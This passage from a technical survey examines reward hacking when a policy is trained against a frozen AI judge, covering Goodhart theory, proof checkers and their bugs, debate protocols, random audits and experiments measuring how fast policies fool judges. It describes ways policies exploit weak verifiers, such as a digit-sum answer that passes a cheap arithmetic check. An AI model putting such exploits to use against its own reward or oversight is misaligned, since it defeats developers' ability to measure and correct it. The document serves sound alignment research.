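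(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q·‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative and reflects how training reinforces what is already common. The first term can have either sign, and is positive when the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over right answers. This might happen if both preferences depend on a confident tone.

In the smallest case, a policy has one answer of each kind and a separate parameter for each. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so the share of errors among accepted answers grows if it starts above half and shrinks if it starts below half. In a real network, answers share parameters, and either term can outweigh the other. A growing q need not reduce true quality, because the policy may also be turning rejected answers into right ones. True quality falls only while the shift toward errors outweighs that gain,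 and the same work proves that this cannot be detected from the training record alone.

### Graded scores and the tail of the error

With graded scores, a wrong answer that the judge accepts can outscore a right one. Iyengar proves that always choosing the top-scoring answer drives accuracy toward the fraction of answers with the highest score that are correct, which may be higher or lower than the fraction correct among all accepted answers. With a score that combined many weak verifiers, choosing the top-scoring answer got 86–93% of MATH-500 problems right, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject judging. On GPQA, the same method got only about 43% right, compared with 46–49% for a single accept-or-reject call.

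If scores have no upper limit, the rarest and largest errors determine which answers score highest. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the judge's error. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose V follows a standard normal distribution, while X is heavy-tailed and exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. Quality of at least 10 then occurs about once in 10²³ samples, but an error of at least 10 occurs once in a thousand. Nearly all extreme scores are therefore due to error, and the answers that receive them have an average quality close to that of an answer picked at random.

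Kwa and colleagues prove that if the judge's error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, true quality in the limit falls back to its starting level, but no lower. If the error is independent of quality and light-tailed, they prove that true quality rises without bound. A judge with such errors would suffice however noisy it was, so b\* would be constant.

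A KL penalty gives no protection against heavy tails. In the example above, a policy could produce errors beyond 1,000 once in a thousand answers instead of once in a billion. This would raise its average score by about 1.5 while adding only 0.013 nats of KL divergence, and the same gain would take even less divergence if the policy aimed at still larger errors. A more accurate judge doesn't help much if it only scales its errors down, because a heavy tail divided by ten is still heavy. A bounded scale, such as one to ten, rules out heavy tails, but many answers may then tie at ten, and the judge would work much like a yes/no judge with a strict threshold.

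The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed. The researchers also searched for token sequences that one of the models would overrate. Putting the best sequence in 1% of answers would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. But true quality did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and light-tailed errors that are independent of quality can't cause that. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that real judges' errors depend on quality.

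Their example of such a dependence is a judge that scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but is noisy about middling ones. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, so the judge is unbiased. Even so, the highest scores go to middling answers that got lucky, and true quality can't pass the top of the middling range no matter how hard the policy is optimized. (The paper gives the limit as the average quality, 0. Working the example through gives 1, the upper edge of the noisy range, but in either case the gains stop.)

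Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what dependence does when quality and error are jointly normal. Let A be the variance of quality, E the variance of the error and C their covariance. Among answers that score above a high threshold m, expected quality is about

m·(A + C)/(A + E + 2C)

They prove this for A greater than E, where the coefficient is always positive. Ordinary regression gives the same coefficient when A is not greater than E, but there it turns negative once C is below −A. With A = 1, E = 4 and C = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers true quality by a quarter of a point. Optimizing against a light-tailed judge can therefore steadily reduce true quality, but only if the judge's errors vary more than quality does. A developer could prevent this with a compute budget large enough to bring E below A, and the budget would not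 have to grow with optimization pressure.

Heavy-tailed errors are worse when they also depend on true quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors tend to come with low quality, and true quality falls to its minimum. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had already distinguished a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

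A judge can also consistently prefer the wrong thing. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025) studies a solvable model in which each answer is a number and the judge prefers numbers close to its own target, which may differ from the truth. Suppose the truth is 100, the policy's answers average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the judge's target is 115. One random answer has an expected squared error of 100. As the number of samples n grows, the answer the judge scores highest approaches 115 and its squared error approaches 225, so the best n is finite. If the judge's target equals the truth, the error instead falls as 1/n².

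Halder and Pehlevan compared the theoretical model with real language models by drawing answers to grade-school mathematics problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scoring them with a 7-billion-parameter judge. They chose among the answers at random, giving more weight to higher scores, and error was lowest at a finite number of samples. With a far more reliable judge, error kept falling, but very slowly. In their slides for the same work, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) report a fitted exponent of 0.187 for this decline, against 2 in the ideal case. They describe the match with theory as qualitative. The theory covers only independent samples, so it doesn't predict when a trained policy would pass its own optimum.

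### Finite evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that hacking is inevitable because no evaluation covers everything that matters. Their argument rests on five axioms:

- The quality of an answer has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation captures K of the N dimensions, with K less than N.
- The policy responds to the evaluation.
- The policy has limited effort to divide among the dimensions.
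- A policy with T tools faces a number of quality dimensions that grows at least in proportion to T², because pairs of tools interact.

Another parameter, λ, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's real goals, drives the policy's behaviour. The policy gives an evaluated dimension the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is the reward for it and w is its true importance. An unevaluated dimension gets only (1 − λ)w. The main theorem is that the policy puts no more effort into unevaluated dimensions than it should, and normally less, so true quality is lower than the best the policy could achieve with the same effort.

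Wang and Huang then claim that if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than T², coverage tends to zero and the severity of hacking grows without bound. The coverage claim nearly restates the assumption, since K can grow no faster than spending while N grows at least as fast as T². The severity claim requires distortion to rise as coverage falls. They cite their main theorem for this, but it proves only that some distortion exists.

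Lower coverage can make the shortfall in quality smaller, as a small example that satisfies the axioms shows. Suppose quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it, every dimension has importance 1, and the judge rewards only one dimension, with r = 1 and λ = 0.5. With two dimensions, total quality is about 5% below the best achievable. With 100 dimensions, coverage falls from a half to a hundredth, but the shortfall is only 0.5% because the single rewarded dimension draws little effort away from the other 99. If r instead grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, the shortfall rises from 11% to 80%. The severity therefore depends on how strongly the evaluation influences the policy, which the axioms do not specify.

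"Under-investment" is also a comparison with an ideal, and it doesn't imply that quality falls over time. If the policy in the example has more effort to allocate, quality improves in every dimension, including the neglected ones. Wang and Huang expect true quality to rise with capability until the policy starts to degrade the evaluation itself, and they only conjecture that this later stage occurs. Quality does fall if training raises λ while effort stays the same. In the two-dimensional example, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the shortfall from 5% to 23%. Real training probably increases both capability and λ, and the theorem doesn't determine which effect is larger.

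Another difficulty is how the theorem counts dimensions. Wang and Huang treat a judge that outputs one overall score as covering a single dimension, but a single score that weighted all N dimensions correctly would give the policy the right incentives. The incentives go wrong when the score is inaccurate, and more judge compute might make it more accurate. The evaluation spending in their theorem covers data collection and evaluator design, not compute per answer. Even if each dimension needed its own share of judge compute, the required budget would grow with the number of tools rather than with optimization pressure.

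### A fixed sample and adaptive questions

Adaptive data analysis, a topic in statistics, offers a more precise version of the idea that a frozen judge becomes less reliable as a policy is optimized against it. An analyst asks for averages over a population, such as the share of people with some trait, and an oracle with only n random samples has to answer each query to within an error τ. If the analyst fixes all m queries in advance, the number of samples needed grows only with log m. If later queries can depend on earlier answers, the analyst can find chance patterns in the sample and base later queries on them. The policy resembles the analyst, and the labelled answers used to build the frozen judge resemble the sample.

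Suppose a judge learned from 1,000 labelled answers, and there are 1,000 features that have nothing to do with quality, such as whether an answer opens with the word "First". By chance, each feature has a correlation of about 0.03 with the labels, either positive or negative. An analyst who learns the sign of each correlation can add up the features with matching signs. The sum correlates strongly with the labels in the sample but has no correlation with quality in the population.

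*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman et al., 2014) explains that an oracle that reports plain averages over n samples can safely answer only about n adaptive queries. It proves that adding random noise to each answer raises this limit to about n², and that a much slower method can answer exponentially many queries. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) shows that no computationally efficient oracle can answer much more than n³ queries, given a standard cryptographic assumption. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowers this bound to about n², which matches what adding noise achieves.

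The bounds also show how much harder repeated adaptation is than a single search. This example uses 5.3 million queries, the number of answers DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated in training, with τ = 0.1 and the theorems' unstated constants set to 1. If all the queries are chosen before any are answered, as in best-of-n, about 1,500 samples are enough. If each query may depend on all previous answers, the guarantee for the noise method requires about 44 million samples. The gap is large, although neither figure is a realistic estimate of how many labels a developer would need.

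The parallel with a judge is loose. A policy submits single answers for scoring, whereas an analyst asks about averages over a population. A judge also generalizes from its labels and from pre-training, and can overrate an answer for reasons unrelated to sampling error. The impossibility proofs use a worst-case analyst who knows the population in advance, hides the content of the queries with encryption and reconstructs the oracle's sample almost item by item. GRPO doesn't use any such deliberate strategy. The proofs show that an efficient oracle can't guarantee valid answers to every possible analyst, but they leave open how many queries it could answer validly for an ordinary one.

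These results bear on whether compute can replace labels. When the data have a moderate number of dimensions, extra computation allows more queries to be answered from the same sample. The slow method of Dwork and colleagues answers far more than any efficient one, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Steinke and Ullman prove that once that number reaches the order of n², where n is the sample size, even a method with unlimited computation fails after about n² queries, and only fresh samples can help.

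## Theoretical arguments that a judge's budget can stay fixed or grow slowly

For some questions, a judge can avoid accepting any wrong answers with very little work. Suppose a policy has to write 8,051 as a product of two whole numbers greater than 1. Trying primes in order finds the answer, 83 × 97, after 23 divisions. Checking it takes one multiplication. The difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognizing one is called the generator–verifier gap, and for factoring it widens rapidly as the numbers grow. For the product of two 50-digit primes, trying primes in order could take about 10⁴⁸ divisions, while checking the answer by long multiplication takes 2,500 products of single digits. Faster factoring methods still take far more work than multiplying.

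Checking a filled-in Sudoku also takes the same amount of work however long the solver spent on it. The checker compares the grid with the printed clues and confirms that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9.

Both checks reject every wrong answer, no matter how long the policy has trained. In the search model, this makes ε exactly zero at a finite budget, so b\* is constant for questions of a given size.

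### Tasks without a cheap check

Few tasks that require a model as judge are like this. In robotics, a camera may not show whether a robot completed its task, a real trial takes time, and a single wrong movement can damage the hardware before anyone reaches a verdict. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robots and finds that verdicts that take fewer resources, come earlier or come more often generally reveal less about the task. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of legal contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so a judge has to get every passage right. Checking work can even be harder than producing it. A programmer may write a program in an afternoon, but showing that it has no security flaw means ruling out every input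 an attacker might try.

A check that uses little compute can also do well on ordinary answers and still be easy to exploit. Suppose the judge in the factoring task only casts out nines, an arithmetic check that compares remainders after division by 9. For 8,051, this check accepts the right answer and rejects about 93% of pairs chosen at random. But a number has the same remainder as the sum of its digits, and multiplying by 10 doesn't change the remainder. The policy can therefore get a perfect score without factoring anything by always answering with 10 and the digit sum. For 8,051 that answer is 10 × 14, which passes even though it equals 140.

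Average accuracy on a test set measures how well a judge recognizes typical good answers. A reward is hard to exploit only if the judge also rejects answers optimized to look good, and this depends on the worst answer the policy can reach. Wan and colleagues similarly distinguish how well a verifier agrees with labels on a fixed set from how it behaves when a search targets inputs it scores wrongly. Brown's point that monitoring is easier than acting therefore supports a fixed judge only if monitoring stays easy when training pushes the policy toward whatever gets past the monitor.

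### Formal proof as a fixed rule

Formal proof is the clearest case of a check that stays reliable when answers are optimized against it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that someone, usually with a computer, has checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a programming language for such proofs, a small program called the kernel does the checking. Because the kernel checks only the finished proof, its work depends on the proof's length and any computations the steps require, but not on the search that found the proof.

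The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a large example. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) The note lists four criteria:

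- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles, which dozens of people had confirmed.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several proof checkers accept the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of these checkers took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64.

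On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports successful checks of both versions, with six checkers accepting the shorter one. The shorter proof took more search in total, since Sernau's group started from the longer one, but it gave the checkers far fewer lines to read.

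Line counts only roughly measure the work of checking a proof. Of the 175,187 files in the long version, five contained computations that exceeded one checker's default step limit, and they passed once Sutherland raised the limit. Harder theorems may also need longer proofs, which take more compute to check. But the policy has to write those proofs, so checking need not take a growing share of the total compute.

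### What a proof checker leaves exposed

A proof checker guarantees only that the formal statement follows from the axioms, and that statement may not capture the intended claim. A Sudoku checker that didn't compare the grid with the clues would have the same weakness, and a policy could pass it every time by submitting one memorized valid grid.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A two-line Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error does no harm to a reward, since no proof of a false statement should pass, but a statement that is easier than intended would reward trivial proofs.

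Statements can also be hard to inspect. The post describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very large theorem in algebra. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 results with accompanying Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never claimed that it did. For the Riemann hypothesis, the risk of a wrong formal statement was small because the statement was already in Mathlib and experts had vetted it. But if a policy itself translates an informal question into Lean, the translation becomes part of its answer and needs its own judge.

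A valid Lean proof may also differ from the written argument it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, report such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The mismatch matters if the policy is meant to be rewarded for the written explanation, but the theorem is still proved if its formal statement is right.

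Checkers can also have bugs. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Ramana Kumar produced with AI assistance in July 2026. Lean's kernel and an outdated version of an independent checker both accepted it. Developers have since fixed both. Lean now includes a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker itself but not in the compiler and runtime it depends on (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). For extra protection, users can run a second version written in another programming language. Running several checkers multiplies the compute needed to judge a proof by a fixed factor, however hard developers train the policy.

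Breitner, who created con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) not having seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean bugs unless someone had asked it to. This is mildly reassuring, but a long training run against a buggy checker could still reinforce an exploit that an agent first found by accident.

### How debate helps a weak judge

Lean can't check most of what people ask language models, but interaction may let a judge settle questions that it couldn't check alone. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a judge of the result of any computation that fits in polynomial memory, even one that takes exponentially long, while the judge works only in polynomial time. ("Polynomial" means growing no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.) But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that these methods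 need a mathematically precise task. If the computation depends on human judgement that the judge can only query as a black box, the main theorems no longer hold. Using two competing provers can overcome this limitation.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed such a competition in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models break a disputed question into smaller and smaller ones until the judge can settle one directly. Suppose one debater claims that a computation of a million steps ends in "yes". It states what the computation looked like halfway through. If the claim is false, at least one half contains an error, and the other debater picks that half. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after about twenty rounds a single step is left for the judge to check. A computation a thousand times as long needs about ten more rounds.

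The 2018 result assumes that both debaters have unlimited compute, so the honest one may have to simulate exponentially many steps. Doubly-efficient debate, introduced by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, removes this requirement. One debater writes out the whole computation, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has T steps, the judge's time grows only with log T and the number of human judgements stays constant. The honest debater wins even if its opponent has unlimited compute. A judge with a nearly fixed budget needs this property to withstand a heavily optimized policy.

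Another version allows for uncertain human judgements. In one example, a debater reviewing studies of caffeine and learning excludes one, claiming that 75% of people would find a methodological flaw in it. If its opponent disputes this claim, human raters look at that study alone. The number of ratings doesn't depend on T, but it grows with K², where K measures how strongly small shifts in individual judgements can affect the final answer. With K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement, though a practical version could presumably use far fewer.

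These arguments assume that the human judgements are sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to a judge that answers some questions wrongly. If the judge reliably accepts a certain kind of bad step, a dishonest debater can build its argument on such steps.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano raised another objection in 2020, the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater may be able to break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that its opponent cannot find the false one.

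Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and the dishonest debater claims that x is prime. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Both debaters can quickly show that x is not prime with a test that doesn't reveal its factors, so they know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But finding a false claim would mean factoring x. The honest debater has to guess which interval to challenge, and after several rounds of further splitting it will almost certainly have challenged a true claim and lost.

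Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making the first debater write out the full argument, which can take a great deal of compute. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a method that still splits the question. A prover divides it into subclaims, and an estimator only has to give a probability for each one. The prover then chooses which subclaim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it earns a reward proportional to the error in that probability.

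In the factoring example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 10% chance of being false. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably choose a true claim, for which the estimate is off by 0.1. After another split into ten, the estimate is typically off by 0.01. The dishonest prover therefore gains very little, even though nobody has found the factor.

An honest prover, in turn, needs an argument that doesn't collapse when the estimator is slightly unsure of everything. The theorem therefore requires stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·ε. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the conclusion that most studies support it is stable with ρ = 4, however many studies there are. A chain of q steps that must all be right has ρ =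 q, the worst possible value. (An earlier version of the theorem contained an error, which the July 2026 version corrects by changing the definition of stability.)

The table compares the resources the three protocols require. For prover–estimator debate, q is the number of subclaims per split, d the number of levels of splitting, n the length of the question, and η the extra reward a dishonest prover might still obtain.

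| Protocol | What the judge must compute | What the debaters must compute | Assumption that carries the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | Polynomial time | No limit; possibly exponentially many steps | Both sides can play optimally |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Time that grows with log T, plus a constant number of human judgements | About T·log T steps for the honest side | A person could check the full written argument, and the debaters can predict that person's judgements |
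| Prover–estimator debate (2025) | Simple calculations in each round and one human judgement at the end | For the estimator, on the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η² steps, each of which may consult the prover | The honest prover can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument |

The estimator needs a moderate amount of compute only for small, stable arguments. The factor q·2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split, is 128 for q = 2 but about 11 billion for q = 10. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and d = 5. Keeping a dishonest prover's extra reward below this requires an even smaller η, so 1/η² exceeds 16 million. An honest prover whose only arguments are unstable may lose despite being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from false ones.

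In doubly-efficient and prover–estimator debate, a second model does much of the scrutiny that the judge would otherwise do, and its compute has to keep pace with the policy's. The judge's budget can then stay nearly fixed, but the total compute used for oversight still grows. The theorems also show only that good debating strategies exist. Whether training finds them is an empirical question, although Kenton and colleagues have found that debate training reduces hacking.

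### Random audits and penalties

A developer can also keep a cheap judge and deter cheating with occasional audits. Let g be the extra reward that an accepted error earns, a the probability that the developer audits the answer, and F the penalty if the audit exposes the error. Cheating changes the expected reward by g − a·F, so it does not pay when

a·F > g

In the train-journey example, the neat wrong answer scored 0.9 and the correct answers 0.6, so g is 0.3. If the developer audits one answer in a thousand, any penalty above 300 is enough. This condition doesn't depend on how long the policy has trained. So as long as scores have an upper limit, the developer can keep the audit rate and the average compute per answer fixed.

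However, the audit has to recognize the error. If it catches only a share c of these errors, the condition becomes a·c·F > g, and no penalty deters an error that the audit always misses. Large penalties also penalize honest mistakes. Suppose honest answers score 0.6 before any audit and are wrong 20% of the time. With a penalty of 3,000, the expected deduction for an honest answer is 0.2 × 0.001 × 3,000 = 0.6, so an honest policy would do no better than one that refused every question and scored zero.

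The condition describes an agent that knows the audit rate and accounts for it before acting, whereas gradient training only responds to the scores of answers the policy has already given. With 512 answers per step, as DeepSeek used, an exploit that appears in 1% of answers occurs about five times per step. If one in a thousand answers is audited and the exploit stays that rare, the first penalty would arrive after about 200 steps on average. Until then, every step reinforces the exploit. Penalties become more frequent as the exploit spreads, but by then training has to undo behavior it has already reinforced.

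GRPO can also cancel the effect of a large penalty, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose that fifteen answers in a group of sixteen receive the same score and one exploit scores higher. The exploit's advantage is then √15, or about +3.9, whatever the size of g. If an audit pushes its score below the others, its advantage is −3.9, whatever the size of F. The average advantage is

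√15·(1 − 2a)

which stays positive unless the developer audits more than half of the answers. A penalty of a million has no more effect here than one that puts the exploit just below the rest.

Without the division, the size of the penalty matters again, but one caught exploit can produce an update hundreds of times larger than usual. More audits with smaller penalties would make training steadier but use more compute. Developers can also use audits to correct the judge's scores instead of to deter the policy. A language model with the audit rule in its prompt might respond before it receives any penalty, but only if earlier training taught it to act on such warnings.

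## Experiments that vary the size and accuracy of a frozen judge

Theory doesn't establish how quickly a real judge's errors become rare as its budget rises, so the shape of b\* has to be studied by experiment. Researchers can train policies against frozen judges of different sizes and record when true quality stops rising with the score.

### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, as the measure of true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Each smaller model served as the frozen judge for a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. A reward model only reads the answer, so its compute per answer is roughly proportional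 to its size, and the judges' compute varied about a thousandfold.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter judge, best-of-10 picked "A sponge", which the judge scored at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. Best-of-100 picked an answer about a tornado, with a judge score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge, so the gold model also makes mistakes. Scores are erratic on single questions but follow smooth curves when averaged over many.

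Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted best were

R = d·(α − β·d) for best-of-n

R = d·(α − β·ln d) for reinforcement learning

Roughly, α is the rate at which optimization initially improves true quality, and β is how strongly the judge's errors reduce that gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near d = 0, because its slope is infinite there.

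True quality peaks at d = α/(2β) in best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) in reinforcement learning. The whole gain is gone at twice the peak distance in best-of-n and at e times the peak distance in reinforcement learning. On these curves, optimizing against any judge with a positive β eventually erases the gain, but this happens later with a larger judge because β shrinks as the judge grows. In best-of-n, both coefficients change roughly with the logarithm of the judge's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, a single α fits all judge sizes and only β changes.

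These curves imply how fast the judge must grow as the number of samples increases, although Gao and colleagues don't calculate this. Suppose that every tenfold increase in judge size moves the best-of-n peak outward by the same distance, say from d = 2 to 2.5, 3 and 3.5. The peaks then fall at about 150, 1,400, 22,000 and 570,000 samples, so successive tenfold increases in judge size multiply the number of samples at the peak by about 10, 16 and 26. The necessary judge size would grow more slowly than any power of the number of samples, but faster than its logarithm.

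In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If a larger judge raises α/β from 2 to 3, the peak moves from d = 2.7 to d = 7.4, so training can run about 2.7 times as long before reaching it. The logarithmic trends can't continue forever, because β would reach zero at some finite size. A β of zero is conceivable in this experiment, since a judge that reproduced the gold model exactly would have no errors to exploit. It is much less clear that any judge could reproduce what people want that exactly.

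The experiment also varied the number of labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than guessing. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, against 0.693 for random guessing, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. New labels therefore helped much more than extra training compute on the old ones. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that judges with equal validation loss withstand optimization equally well, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss, which fits the judge account.

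### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Under the gap account, a stronger policy should exploit the same judge sooner. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that both overoptimized by almost the same amount. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but true quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, whether the judge had 12 million parameters or 3 billion. This is evidence against the gap account, but it comes from only two policy sizes.

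Wang tested the two accounts more directly by crossing policies with judges, so that some pairings had similar gaps but different judges. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which initially solved 33% and 61% of held-out grade-school mathematics problems. The eight judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and ranged from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and answered with a single token, "Yes" or "No". The reward was a calibrated score based on how much more likely the judge found "Yes" than "No". Each GRPO step used 64 answers, with no KL penalty.

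For each pairing, Wang set the acceptance threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of right answers. The fooled fraction is

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

where FPR is the judge's current false-positive rate and FPR₀ is the rate before training. With the 0.5B policy, for example, the false-positive rate of the 3B Qwen judge rose from 27% to 86%, which gives a fooled fraction of about 0.8. The depth of hacking is the average of h over steps 101 to 150. The onset is the step at which h first reaches a threshold, either 0.3 or 0.5, and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows.

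Wang measured a judge's accuracy as its AUC, the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Across the 12 pairings, hacking was shallower when the judge was more accurate (Spearman rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Hacking depth was less strongly correlated with the capability gap (−0.30), and the interval for that correlation included zero.

Wang had also chosen two comparisons, each between two policy-judge pairings, before running the decisive experiments. In one, the 0.5B policy trained against the 3B Qwen judge, and the 1.5B policy against the 7B Qwen judge. The gap, which is the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy, was 2.40 with the 3B judge and 1.49 with the 7B judge. The gap account therefore predicts that h should take at least as long to reach 0.5 with the 3B judge. Instead, h reached 0.5 about 3.5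 times sooner with the 3B judge, after 26 steps instead of 90, and the final depth was 0.82 instead of 0.41. In the other comparison, h again reached 0.5 sooner in the pairing with the larger gap, by a factor of 1.9.

These comparisons contradict the gap account, but the experiment as a whole can't formally separate it from the judge account. For a given policy, the gap is the judge's log-odds minus a constant, so with only two policies the two measures are hard to tell apart. For both depth and onset, the 95% interval for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero. Wang adds that these intervals are probably too narrow, because the pairings share judges and policies.

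The only pairing with a judge smaller than its policy matched a 0.6B Qwen3 judge with the 1.5B policy. At the 0.3 threshold, this judge was hacked after 18 steps, compared with 17 for the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge. Both were almost completely fooled by the end. The 0.6B judge solved about as many problems as the policy did, so the result is weak evidence about judges much less capable than their policies.

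Model family mattered about as much as size. Within each family, the larger judge was fooled less deeply, the same direction of effect that Kenton and colleagues saw when they weakened a frozen judge. But among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the depth against the 0.5B policy was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo, so a developer could not have predicted these results from the judge budget alone.

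None of the 12 pairings clearly improved the policy's accuracy on held-out problems, measured by its single most likely answer to each. Wang then repeated the training with the answer key as the reward to test whether the judges were the cause. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 percentage points, so the judge reward had been limiting it. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, which is within the noise, so its lack of progress may come from the short training recipe. The recipe does not explain why the 0.5B policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% in 150 steps under the 1.5B Qwen judge, since it stayed at about 32% with the answer key.

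These results come from one task and one prompt, with two to four runs per pairing. The answer parser also marked some correct answers wrong. In a check of 300 accepted answers that it had marked wrong, 17 were right, and 12 of those came from the 1.5B policy with the 7B Qwen judge. Correcting this makes that judge look somewhat better and widens the difference in depth in the 3.5-fold comparison.

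### An exchange rate in judge calls

Wang's onsets allow a rough estimate of how judge compute relates to optimization pressure. The calculation, which is not Wang's, measures optimization pressure by multiplying the onset in steps by the 64 answers judged per step. It assumes that judge compute is proportional to parameter count, since all the judges read similar text and write one token.

| Judge (with the 0.5B policy) | Judge size ÷ policy size | AUC before training | Onset at h = 0.3, in steps | Judge calls before onset | Depth |
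|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 3.1 | 0.740 | 14.0 | About 900 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3B | 6.3 | 0.844 | 17.4 | About 1,100 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 7B | 15.5 | 0.885 | 49.4 | About 3,200 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3B | 6.6 | 0.762 | 18.7 | About 1,200 | 0.83 |
| Llama 8B | 16.4 | 0.842 | 23.0 | About 1,500 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 1B | 3.0 | 0.759 | 12.9 | About 800 | 0.99 |
| OLMo 7B | 14.9 | 0.829 | 17.2 | About 1,100 | 0.85 |

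Moving from the 1.5B to the 3B Qwen judge doubles the budget and allows 1.24 times as many judge calls before onset. Moving from 3B to 7B multiplies the budget by about 2.5 and allows 2.8 times as many calls. No single power law b\* = k·p^α fits both steps, because α would have to be about 3.3 for the first and about 0.9 for the second.

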